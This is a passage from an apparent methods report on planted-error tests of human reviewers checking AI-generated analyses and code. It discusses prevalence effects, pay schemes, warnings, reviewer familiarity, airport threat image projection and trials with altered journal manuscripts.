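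In the visual-search studies, feedback also contributed to the shift in criterion, which was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the prevalence effect for jobs without feedback.

In some sorting tasks without feedback, the prevalence effect reverses. As members of a category become rare, people start to include borderline cases, a tendency called prevalence-induced concept change. Similarly, a reviewer whose AI system had improved might begin to object to trivial flaws. Reviewers of data analyses seldom learn which errors they missed, so their work resembles the tasks without feedback. The prevalence effect may therefore be weaker in ordinary review than the formula implies,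 though nobody has tested this.

Telling people the base rate can also produce the prevalence effect, even without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew the share of cancerous cells in advance and got no feedback during the main part. They missed a larger proportion of the cancerous cells as that share fell, and missed 51.1% of them when it was 10%.

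More reviewers didn't help at that rate. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each picture, and it missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. If each person is right with probability r, a majority of three is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which is less than r when r is below one half. The students were wrong in the same direction, so voting made their misses more frequent. An organisation that asks three colleagues to vote on each analysis could have the same problem. Sending back any analysis that one of them doubts would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

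Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images for prizes. A third of the pictures each person saw had known answers, and users got feedback on those. The researchers set the share of feedback pictures showing cancerous cells at 20% for some groups and 50% for others. Of the pictures without known answers, 20% showed cancerous cells in every group.

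When 20% of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells, people missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other pictures and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which made the two kinds of mistake much more evenly balanced. Raising the share of cancerous cells in the feedback pictures from 20% to 50% also raised their share among all the pictures a person saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the higher overall share.

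The platform also asked some groups for a probability instead of a yes or no, which let Epping and colleagues use the pictures with known answers to correct the judgments afterwards. The average of nine people's ratings was systematically too low for cancerous cells, so they estimated how far to raise it. In the groups with 20% feedback, the corrected averages missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and falsely flagged about 3% of the healthy ones, while the averages of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. A company that mixes planted errors with ordinary analyses could do something similar if enough people rate each analysis.

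Remedies that raise the catch rate often do so by making people more willing to object. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. These included forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

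### Silent defects in code from an AI agent

The *Looks Fine to Me* study is closer to data analysis and shows how quickly reviewers' caution can change. After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote a function, which had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

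Each participant got six tasks in two rounds of three. Each round had one task in which the agent's code was correct, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. A visible failure was a mistake that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. A silent defect was a planted error that the checks didn't detect. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

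The silent defects were like the faults that reviewers meet in queries:

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
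| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Work out members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) and recognised at least four more but could not repair them, so they noticed at least 45%. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the error, so a test with only one or two of these errors could have produced a much higher or lower rate.

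In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks, but in 23 of these they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they ran a test whose output exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the output and didn't realise what it meant. For the billing task, a useful test was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge instead would have revealed nothing about refunds, however careful the participant was.

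The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. About the same share of people checked, but more of them checked the right thing. Some had become suspicious after seeing their results, and one participant who had failed a task thought there might be "a trap in the questions". Participants had also had more practice by then. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that went without results between the rounds, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from seeing results and how much from practice.

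Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix (79%). They were nearly as confident about those defects as about the ones they fixed, so a manager couldn't have used confidence to decide which code needed a second look. Time spent was more useful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though the difference may partly reflect the time it takes to repair code.

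Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure didn't make participants more careful overall on the tasks that followed, as Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it would. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after. But the position of the correct task seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after the visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between.

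If this pattern is real, one good result was enough to make people complacent again. But the evidence is thin. The 9% comes from only six people, whose tasks partly differed from the other group's. A permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gave p = 0.046. The published counts are also inconsistent, since 12 and 1 successes make 13 but the 40% figure implies 14. If the missing success belongs to the small group, its rate would be 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

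Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, as was half of the code that passed the checks, so these results don't measure how vigilant reviewers are when errors are rare. Even with errors this common, participants let most of the silent defects through.

### What a realistic base rate costs

To collect 100 reviews of wrong analyses, a tester needs 200 reviews in total if half the analyses are wrong, 2,000 if 5% are wrong, and 10,000 if 1% are wrong. At ten minutes per review, 200 reviews take about 33 hours and 2,000 take about 333 hours. Evans and colleagues gave this as one reason for running the low-prevalence half of their study in the clinic, since reading thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory would have been impractical.

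The extra reviews add little if the tester only wants to know how well people tell wrong analyses from correct ones. For reviewers with a d' of 2 who use the best criterion, the standard error of d' is about 0.21 in the 200-review test and 0.16 in the 2,000-review test. A test with about 340 reviews at a 50% base rate would be as precise as the larger test. A realistic base rate is worth the extra reviews when the tester wants to know how readily people object at work, which a test with 50% errors can't measure.

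The designs below are all meant to get that information with a manageable number of reviews. The counts are for a tester who wants at least 100 reviews of wrong analyses, and the randomised test collects 100 of these at each error rate.

| Design | Reviews needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions: 20 people, 100 analyses each, 5 wrong | 2,000 | Some information about each person | Fatigue, and each error found affects later reviews |
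| One error each: 100 people, 20 analyses each | 2,000 | No earlier planted error to put people on guard | No catch rate for any individual |
| Randomised base rates: 10%, 30% and 50% | About 1,530 | Measures how the catch rate changes with the base rate | Needs extrapolation to 5% or lower |
| Undisclosed rate, half the analyses wrong | 200 | Cheap | Reviewers soon notice that errors are common |

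Long sessions are the easiest to organise because they need the fewest people. But 100 analyses at ten minutes each would take one reviewer more than two working days, and performance on the last ones would depend on stamina as well as skill. Even in the coding study, which had only six tasks, two participants had no usable result for the last one. Dissanayake and colleagues take this as a sign of attrition at the end of the session, though one of the two had worked on the task at length and only the outcome was missing. If people are more alert just after finding an error, the tester also has to vary the order of analyses between reviewers, or the results will depend on which analyses happen to come after an easy error.

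Giving each person a single error avoids that problem. Each of the 100 reviewers would get a different mix of analyses and errors, so the result wouldn't depend on one hard case. Each person would spend about three and a half hours reviewing, less than in long sessions, but the total number of reviews would be the same.

The tester can reduce the total number of reviews by showing each reviewer fewer correct analyses before the error, since even twenty analyses are too few to learn a 5% base rate precisely. Nine correct analyses in a row would occur 63% of the time at a 5% base rate, 39% of the time at 10% and about 0.2% of the time at 50%. Reviewers who have seen nine correct analyses have good reason to think errors are fairly rare but can't tell 5% from 10%. Giving each reviewer ten analyses, with the error near the end, would bring the total down to 1,000 reviews. The position of the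 error should still vary, because people who have finished may tell colleagues where it was.

To measure how strongly rarity affects a particular group of reviewers, a tester can randomly assign them to sets with different shares of wrong analyses, as Anthis and colleagues did with 10%, 30% and 50%. For a d' of 2, and when misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the formula predicts catch rates of 46%, 72% and 84% at those shares. If the measured rates were close to these, it would be reasonable to expect a catch rate of about 32% when 5% of analyses are wrong. If the rates were about the same at every share, the reviewers either weren't adjusting to what they saw or hadn't seen enough analyses to do so. Visual search research offers limited help with the extrapolation, because Caruso and colleagues found few experiments with target shares between 10% and 30% or below 1%.

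Keeping the base rate secret takes no extra work, and a tester will usually want to combine it with one of the other designs. Announcing a rate of 5% could produce a prevalence effect by itself, as in the experiments with students, while announcing 50% would encourage people to hunt for errors. Even if the rate is secret, people who know they are in a test of error detection will expect errors, and after finding five mistakes in ten analyses they will expect more. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations that people form from experience affect a search differently from those that come from instructions. To learn what reviewers expected, the tester can ask each of them at the end what share of the analyses they thought were wrong.

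What reviewers catch may depend on how common each kind of mistake is, as well as on the overall share of wrong analyses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. But if reviewers respond to the rarity of each kind of mistake as the players seem to have done with items, a test in which half the analyses are wrong could still give a realistic catch rate for missing filters, as long as missing filters are as rare in the test as they are at work.

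## How do pay, warnings and familiarity with the task affect the result?

A reviewer who misses an error at work may have to explain it to a client, whereas a participant in a planted-error test usually loses only what the tester deducts from their pay. The pay scheme therefore determines how bad a miss is for the participant compared with a false alarm, and so how much evidence a sensible participant will want before reporting an error.

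### What each pay scheme rewards

Suppose participants with a d' of 2 each review 100 analyses, five of which are wrong, and want to earn as much as possible. The table shows the policy that earns the most under each of five pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Earnings | Earnings from approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per correct verdict | 32% | 0.7% | $9.60 | $9.50 |
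| $1.90 per error caught, 10 cents per correct analysis passed | 84% | 16% | $15.99 | $9.50 |
| $1.90 per error caught, 10-cent fine per false alarm | 84% | 16% | $6.49 | $0 |
| $1.90 per error caught, nothing else | 100% | 100% | $9.50 | $0 |
| Flat $10 | Any | Any | $10 | $10 |

When every correct verdict earns the same, a miss is penalized no more than a false alarm, and the catch rate that earns the most is the 32% calculated earlier. Someone who approves all 100 analyses unread then earns only ten cents less than someone who checks every one. Paying 19 times as much for a correct verdict on a wrong analysis as on a right one raises the catch rate that earns the most to 84%, and the gain from checking to about $6.50. A tester who pays this way learns what people can catch when they have a reason to object, but not how they behave when an ordinary employer pays them.

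The best threshold for flagging an analysis depends only on the differences in pay between right and wrong verdicts. A 10-cent fine for each false alarm has the same effect on it as a 10-cent reward for each correct analysis passed. If both kinds of correct verdict pay the same, adding an equal fine for misses and false alarms doesn't change the best threshold. In one study, participants gained 5 cents for a correct decision and lost 2 cents for an incorrect one. A correct decision was therefore always worth 7 cents more than an incorrect one, so the pay gave participants no more reason to avoid misses than false alarms.

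Paying participants only for the errors they find rewards them for flagging everything. Asking them to point to the mistake limits this, though they can still gain by listing every doubt. Under flat pay, how readily participants flag an error depends on habit, conscience and guesses about what the researcher wants. This may be closer to a salaried analyst's situation, but it gives participants in a hurry no financial reason to slow down.

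When errors are rare, a bonus for passing a fixed score can give participants no reason to look for them. Another study paid $5 to everyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. If 5% of the analyses contained errors, a participant who approved everything would score 95% and earn the bonus. Contests are harder to analyse because the best strategy depends on what the other participants do. Someone who expects to finish in the middle loses nothing by gambling on doubtful cases, and someone who expects to lose has no reason to try.

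Both of those studies come from *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of pay in 97 experiments on decision-making with AI, all using workers from online platforms. Of the papers it covered, 52 mentioned a bonus, 12 discussed the pay's possible effect, and 8 didn't mention pay at all. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts. Only five papers discussed how the researchers told participants about the pay scheme, although people can't respond to a scheme they haven't understood. In one of these, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone.

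### Does money make people better at checking?

The calculations so far have assumed that d' is fixed, but checking a data analysis takes effort, and people might try harder if they are paid. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why paying for accuracy is a poor way to increase effort when an AI system is reliable. In the paper's model, a person either submits the AI's output unchanged or spends effort looking for a mistake. The effort improves the result only if the AI was wrong, which happens with probability p.

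In the simplest version of the model, a person who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, finds a mistake with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2 dollars. If the employer pays R dollars for each correct output and a share p of outputs are wrong, the person's best choice is e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.8 when 5% of outputs are wrong, the employer has to pay $16 per output. When 1% are wrong, the employer has to pay $80, although the effort costs the person only 32 cents. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay keeps growing as mistakes become rarer, though perhaps more slowly, under any scheme that depends only on whether the submitted outputs are correct. Checking a random sample of the outputs doesn't avoid the problem.

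The proposed remedy is to plant errors and pay people for correcting them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the employer pays $16 for each one the person corrects, the best effort is again 0.8, however accurate the AI system is. The bonuses average 64 cents per output. This works because the employer knows where the planted errors are and can plant them as often as necessary.

Yin and colleagues' model leaves out false alarms, because the people in it either correct a real mistake or accept the output. In a test that asks only for "right" or "wrong", the same bonus would reward flagging everything, so the tester would have to add a fine or require a corrected query. They also assume that people know all the rates and calculate the best response. Their experiments use real survey and protein data but simulate the workers.

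*Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines a similar choice for an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial statements drafted by an AI system. The reviewer could look up one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours of lost time. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time over checking none only if more than 4.5% of the drafts are wrong (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes). The reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it made more lookups as the rate rose.

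A human participant spends the three minutes but does not lose the ten hours. Unless the pay makes up the difference, it is sensible for a participant to check one line and move on, and the catch rate will be low for a reason mostly unrelated to skill.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. In the largest, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 members of an online panel checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors modelled on ones that language models had made. Everyone checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong.

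Half of the participants could win £0.75 on top of their £1.95 basic pay if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, misses or false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the prize was too small or seemed out of reach. It was worth an average of 7.5 pence per eligible person, so the result is weak evidence about what a larger or more certain reward would do.

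A little extra work had a clearer effect than the bonus. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others could just click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was nearly the same (68% against 66%). This is consistent with the extra work raising their criterion for rejecting a figure. A tester who asks reviewers to explain or repair every error they report should expect fewer reports.

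*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for accuracy on people who checked facts with and without AI help. Without help, their overall accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. On the items that an AI model had got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). The bonus may have made people try harder on difficult items, but the evidence is weak. When people had AI help, the bonus didn't significantly reduce their over-reliance on it.

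In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money made people ask for AI advice less often. They also gave more correct answers when advice was available, but not when it was unavailable. This suggests that the money made them more careful about the advice but no better at working out answers by themselves. The advice had reduced their willingness to say "I don't know", and the money didn't fully restore it.

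None of these results measures skill (d') separately from readiness to object (the criterion) under different payoffs. A tester can do that by randomly assigning reviewers to equal pay or the 19-to-1 scheme and giving both groups the same analyses. If the higher pay for catches only moves the criterion, d' will be about the same in both groups. If it also makes people open the payments table, d' will be higher in the 19-to-1 group.

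### Warnings

The instructions affect how common participants think errors are. Participants told to "find the mistake in this analysis" know there is one and only have to locate it. The result shows what people can find when they know they should keep looking, and they can't raise false alarms about correct analyses because every analysis contains an error. A warning that "the AI sometimes makes mistakes", which is close to the one in Virk and Liu's surveys, leaves open whether this particular analysis is wrong. Participants given no warning rely on whatever expectations they have from using such tools, which is probably the best match for a workplace whose software displays no warning either.

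Warning people about a specific type of error can help them find it. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them software engineers, reviewed code containing two planted security flaws. One was an error message that revealed sensitive information, and the other was an unsafe encryption method. Some participants got no special instructions, and the others heard that the researchers were interested in security. Braz and colleagues report that this instruction made people eight times as likely to detect the flaws. Also giving them a security checklist made no significant difference, even when it was tailored to the two flaws. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, many developers who had missed a flaw found it after hearing that it was there.

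The reviewers evidently had the knowledge but weren't applying it. An equivalent hint for a data analysis would be "check that no order counts twice". This would probably raise the catch rate for added joins a lot, but might lower it for missing filters by drawing attention away from them. A tester who gives such a hint should report the result as a test of review with a hint.

People can also become suspicious without a warning. Survey researchers sometimes use trick questions to identify participants who aren't reading, for instance by hiding an instruction to ignore the question and tick a particular box. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) presented this as a way to increase statistical power, since careless answers add noise. But *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks* (Hauser and Schwarz,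 2015) found that people who answered a trick question first did better on reasoning problems that reward careful thought, because the question had taught them to look for more tricks. In a university press release, *Online survey researchers should be cautious* (2015), Hauser warned that studies using such questions may produce results that wouldn't occur when people think as they normally do.

An obvious planted error near the start of a test could have the same effect on everything that follows, but the evidence for this is mixed. A later study, *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016), found that trick questions didn't stop the context of a survey question from influencing the answers. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful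 difference in how people judged the next seven. But participants who accepted the wrong figures would have learned nothing from them, so the experiment may not have made many people suspicious.

### Does it matter that the work is labelled as AI-made?

A label saying that an AI system did the work might act as a warning. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four short pieces of code, which contained four, two, two and no planted bugs. The description of each piece said whether AI had helped to write it, and the page also gave the author's rank, either the lowest level or principal engineer. The researchers assigned these labels at random, so the same code appeared with each of them.

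The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. Its estimated effect on perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. That rules out a penalty as large as the one in an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, which would be about −0.28 on the same scale. The penalty in that study came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI tools, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Engineers did rate the same code as worse when its author was labeled junior, although they left about as many comments.

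The main limitation for planted-error tests is that Butler and colleagues didn't measure how many bugs the engineers found. Two reviewers can leave the same number of comments and find different numbers of bugs, so the label could have changed the catch rate without changing anything the study recorded. Some engineers may also have overlooked the label. In the optional written feedback, 28 of 238 responses mentioned AI when the label said the author had used it, and 7 of 236 did when the label said the author hadn't. The AI label also said that a person had used a tool, which is different from saying that an AI agent wrote a report alone.

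Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study Butler and colleagues required at least one comment. In a planted-error test, this rule would also force reviewers of the clean code to comment, and the tester couldn't tell a false alarm from a comment made only to meet the requirement. Requiring a verdict instead, with "no errors found" as one of the choices, avoids this problem.

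### Attention checks in code completion

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a programming course a tool that suggests the next line of code as the user types. As a check, the tool occasionally suggested a line that didn't fit, such as one that counts down where the program should count up. Students who accepted the line failed the check. The students didn't know about the checks, and the university's ethics board approved the deception.

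Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing Tab also failed far more checks (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly). Hutchison and colleagues take frequent acceptance as a sign of reduced engagement. But a student who accepts nearly everything will also accept wrong lines, whatever the reason. The correlation may therefore have more to do with a general readiness to accept suggestions than with an inability to tell good lines from bad ones.

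Ignoring a wrong line also counted as passing the check, so a student who never looked at the suggestions would have a perfect record. On average, students ignored 36 suggestions and accepted 18. To measure sensitivity, one would compare the share of wrong lines each student accepted with the share of good lines they accepted. The good lines would serve the same purpose as clean controls in a planted-error test.

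Researchers often discard participants who fail an attention check. In a test of vigilance, this removes some of the careless people whose misses should count, so the measured catch rate will be too high. Testers who want to exclude people, for instance those who approved everything within seconds, should set the rule in advance and report the results with and without them.

Researchers running a planted-error test don't always need to keep the errors completely secret from participants. The consent form can say, much as the *EduPanel* instructions did, that some analyses may contain errors, without saying how many or where they came from.

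### Four kinds of familiarity

Reviewers can know the data, the subject, the language of the code or the AI tool, and each kind of knowledge helps with different errors. In the example of the small shop, where a manager wants the value of paid orders, they divide like this:

| What the reviewer knows | Example | Error it helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Some orders have two payments, and cancelled orders stay in the table | Added join, missing filter |
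| The subject | Businesses usually leave refunded sales out of their totals | Missing filter, wrong definition |
| The language | A join can repeat rows before the query sums them | Added join |
| The tool | This AI system often leaves out conditions that nobody stated | Missing filter |

Beck and colleagues provide the best evidence on how knowledge of the subject affects checking. Participants corrected 82% of digit errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions count. The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, so participants apparently couldn't apply them.

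Lack of subject knowledge also produced false alarms. One figure, for BlackBerry, was correct, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, from the local grid or from their own supply contracts. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject therefore misses more errors and objects to more correct work, which lowers d' in a way that changing the pay can't fix.

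Knowing the programming language helps people more in spotting an added join, which is visible in the code, than in spotting a missing filter. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better Python programmers fixed more silent defects, but that experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Attitudes towards AI may matter more than experience with it. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants a week before the task and found that those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but raised more false alarms.

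Of the three factors, knowledge of the data has the least direct evidence. None of the experiments described here varied how long reviewers had worked with the tables, although an analyst's colleagues would probably name this first as what makes a good checker. The closest evidence comes from *EntSQL*, where experts matched the reference answer far more often when they had a note of the company's rule.

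People tested on an unfamiliar database lack several things that help them at work. The shop's manager knows that a normal total is around 350 and would wonder about 550, but a stranger has no normal total to compare it with. The manager also knows what the question meant and whether "sales" included refunds. The manager has to pay the packer, while a stranger loses no money by accepting 550 and will probably spend less time checking it. A stranger does have the small advantage of not hoping for a particular answer, whereas a manager who wants a good month may gladly accept 550.

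Too much familiarity causes different problems. A reviewer who remembers last quarter's total can reject a wrong one without checking anything, which catches the error but won't help with next quarter's figures. Reviewers may also have written the original analysis, or they may know about an unplanted error that the tester missed, in which case their justified objection counts as a false alarm. If each team reviews only analyses of the tables it knows, a difference in catch rates between teams could come from the reviewers or from the analyses.

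### Students, online panels and working analysts

Students are easy to recruit and often know the language, but they rarely know the subject or have had to answer for a wrong figure. Hutchison and colleagues gave students course credit for taking part, regardless of performance, which is fair but gives them little reason to check hard. Students may also respond less to rank. Butler and colleagues point out that in an earlier study with students, the author's seniority didn't affect judgments of code quality, and they suggest that professionals react to rank because they work in hierarchies. If so, a test with students would miss the effect of a report coming from the head of finance.

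Online panels make large samples affordable. Basic pay for the 2,784 people in the emissions task came to about £5,400, and a sample that large can reveal even small effects. But those participants had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on the same platform, so many had probably met attention checks before and knew how to look for them. Few panel members can review SQL, and a tester who needs that skill should ask candidates to write a short query, since people may overstate their skills to get into a paid study.

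Working analysts are the most knowledgeable participants and the most expensive, although Butler and colleagues recruited 447 engineers inside one company in four weeks by offering only a draw for four $50 gift cards. Each session took about half an hour and covered four pieces of code, which is enough for ratings but far too few to measure anyone's d'. People who volunteer may also care more about reviewing than those who don't.

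A panel is a reasonable choice for comparing two displays or two pay schemes, because the same lack of knowledge affects both groups. To estimate the catch rate of a particular finance department, the tester needs people from that department, or at least people who do the same job with similar data.

### Giving reviewers a fair chance

Testers can reduce the disadvantage of an unfamiliar database by letting analysts study it first. They could give analysts the tables for an hour and ask them to answer a few simple questions with their own queries. A short quiz would then show whether the analysts had learned the facts that the planted errors depend on, such as whether an order can have two payments. If a random half of the participants skip the study period but still take the quiz, the difference in d' between the groups measures how much this familiarity helps. An hour of study can't replace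 a year of working with the tables, but the comparison would show whether reviewers miss errors because they don't know the data or because they don't check.

Another option is to test each team on its own tables. The tester takes past analyses from each team, preferably from a period or breakdown whose figures nobody remembers, and plants the same kinds of error in all of them, such as one missing filter and one added join per team. People who worked on the originals shouldn't review them. The analyses still differ in difficulty, so every team should also review a common set based on a database that none of them knows. If the sales team does better than the finance team on its own tables but not on the common set, the sales tables may be easier, or the team may know its data better. If it does better on both, its members are probably better reviewers.

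To restore ownership, the tester can let analysts send in questions they want answered. The AI system answers them, the tester checks the answers and plants an error in some, and the analysts review them. This takes a lot of work because the tester has to find the correct answer to every question. It also gives each analysis only one reviewer who asked for it. The tester must give everyone the correct answers as soon as the review is over, before anyone acts on a wrong one.

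Consequences are easier to imitate. After reviewing the shop's total, each participant could decide whether to hire the packer. They would lose, say, 50 cents for hiring one the shop doesn't need or for failing to hire one it does. The tester can set the two losses to match those in the real job. Participants then have a reason to care about how large an error is, as well as whether there is one.

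## Can errors be planted in real work?

Airports have shown security screeners images of fake weapons during ordinary work for more than twenty years, and researchers have sent journal reviewers papers with deliberate flaws. In both cases, someone had to make sure that a miss did no harm. This is easy at an airport because the weapon is only an image. But a wrong sales total can lead a manager to hire a packer, so a team that reviews AI-generated queries needs a way to remove any planted errors its reviewers miss.

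### Weapons that are not in the bag

Threat image projection puts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of records from a European airport where the system added fictional weapons to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without the added image, since a real knife could be lying next to the fictional one. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. When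 a screener misses a fictional weapon, the system only records the miss.

The method trains screeners and measures each one's hit rate. European Union rules prescribe extra training for anyone below a threshold. The added images also make targets less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and the feedback should keep screeners motivated.

The best evidence that screeners' scores on projected images reflect how well they find real prohibited items comes from covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to carry such items through security. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 of these tests with the same screeners' projection scores. Screeners found 79% of the real items, and the odds of finding one were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average. An earlier study found a moderate correlation in one data set and none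 in another.

Hit rates were higher for projected images than for real items, so a screener who scores 90% on projected images won't necessarily find 90% of real weapons. Screeners at one airport also thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. A screener who rejects a lot of bags would do well on both the projected images and the covert tests, so the link between them may partly reflect how readily screeners reject bags.

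The average score rose over the four years, possibly because the screeners improved or because they had learned the images. Each of the two types of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Staff at a company that reuses the same twenty faulty queries would learn to recognize them much sooner.

### Reactor drills and altered manuscripts

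Nuclear power stations rehearse faults openly on simulators, where a mistake damages nothing, instead of hiding them in ordinary shifts. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators who want to keep active status must practise abnormal events, pass a test every year, and work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who work too few shifts must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. The drills train operators and the test measures their competence, but neither shows whether operators would notice a fault during an ordinary shift, because they already know that something is about to go wrong.

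Gan and Gan give no evidence on how well these rules preserve operators' ability to detect faults. Their closest evidence is a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. They suggest that organisations apply similar rules to people who check automated work, requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervision for those who fall behind.

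Their model shows why this might be necessary. In a simulated organisation with a very good automated checker, people and checker together detect 99.3% of errors, but people alone detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, they detect 86.8% together, but people alone detect 75.0% because they keep practising. These numbers depend on the chosen parameters. A team whose software screens queries before people see them could plant some errors with that software switched off.

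Journal reviewers' work is closer to checking a data analysis, since they read a finished report and advise on whether to believe it. In a trial described in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database, and 221 returned reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

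One group received the paper in the journal's usual way without knowing about the study, while another received the same request but knew about it. Godlee and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between any of the groups, although their 1998 summary gives only a combined average for these two, 1.9 weaknesses. With about 44 reports per group, the trial could have missed a modest difference. Nearly half of the reviewers sent no report, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

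The reviewers' advice could do little harm, because the journal had already accepted the original paper. But three of the five groups of reviewers saw the authors' names, so many of the authors' colleagues received a flawed paper that seemed to be the authors' own work.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The test papers were published trials with the authors' names removed, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Removing the names protects the authors, though a reviewer might recognise the original or look it up. The researchers planted nine major errors and five minor ones in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three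 in ten.

More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed the biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Every test paper in both trials contained errors, so neither trial gives a false-alarm rate.

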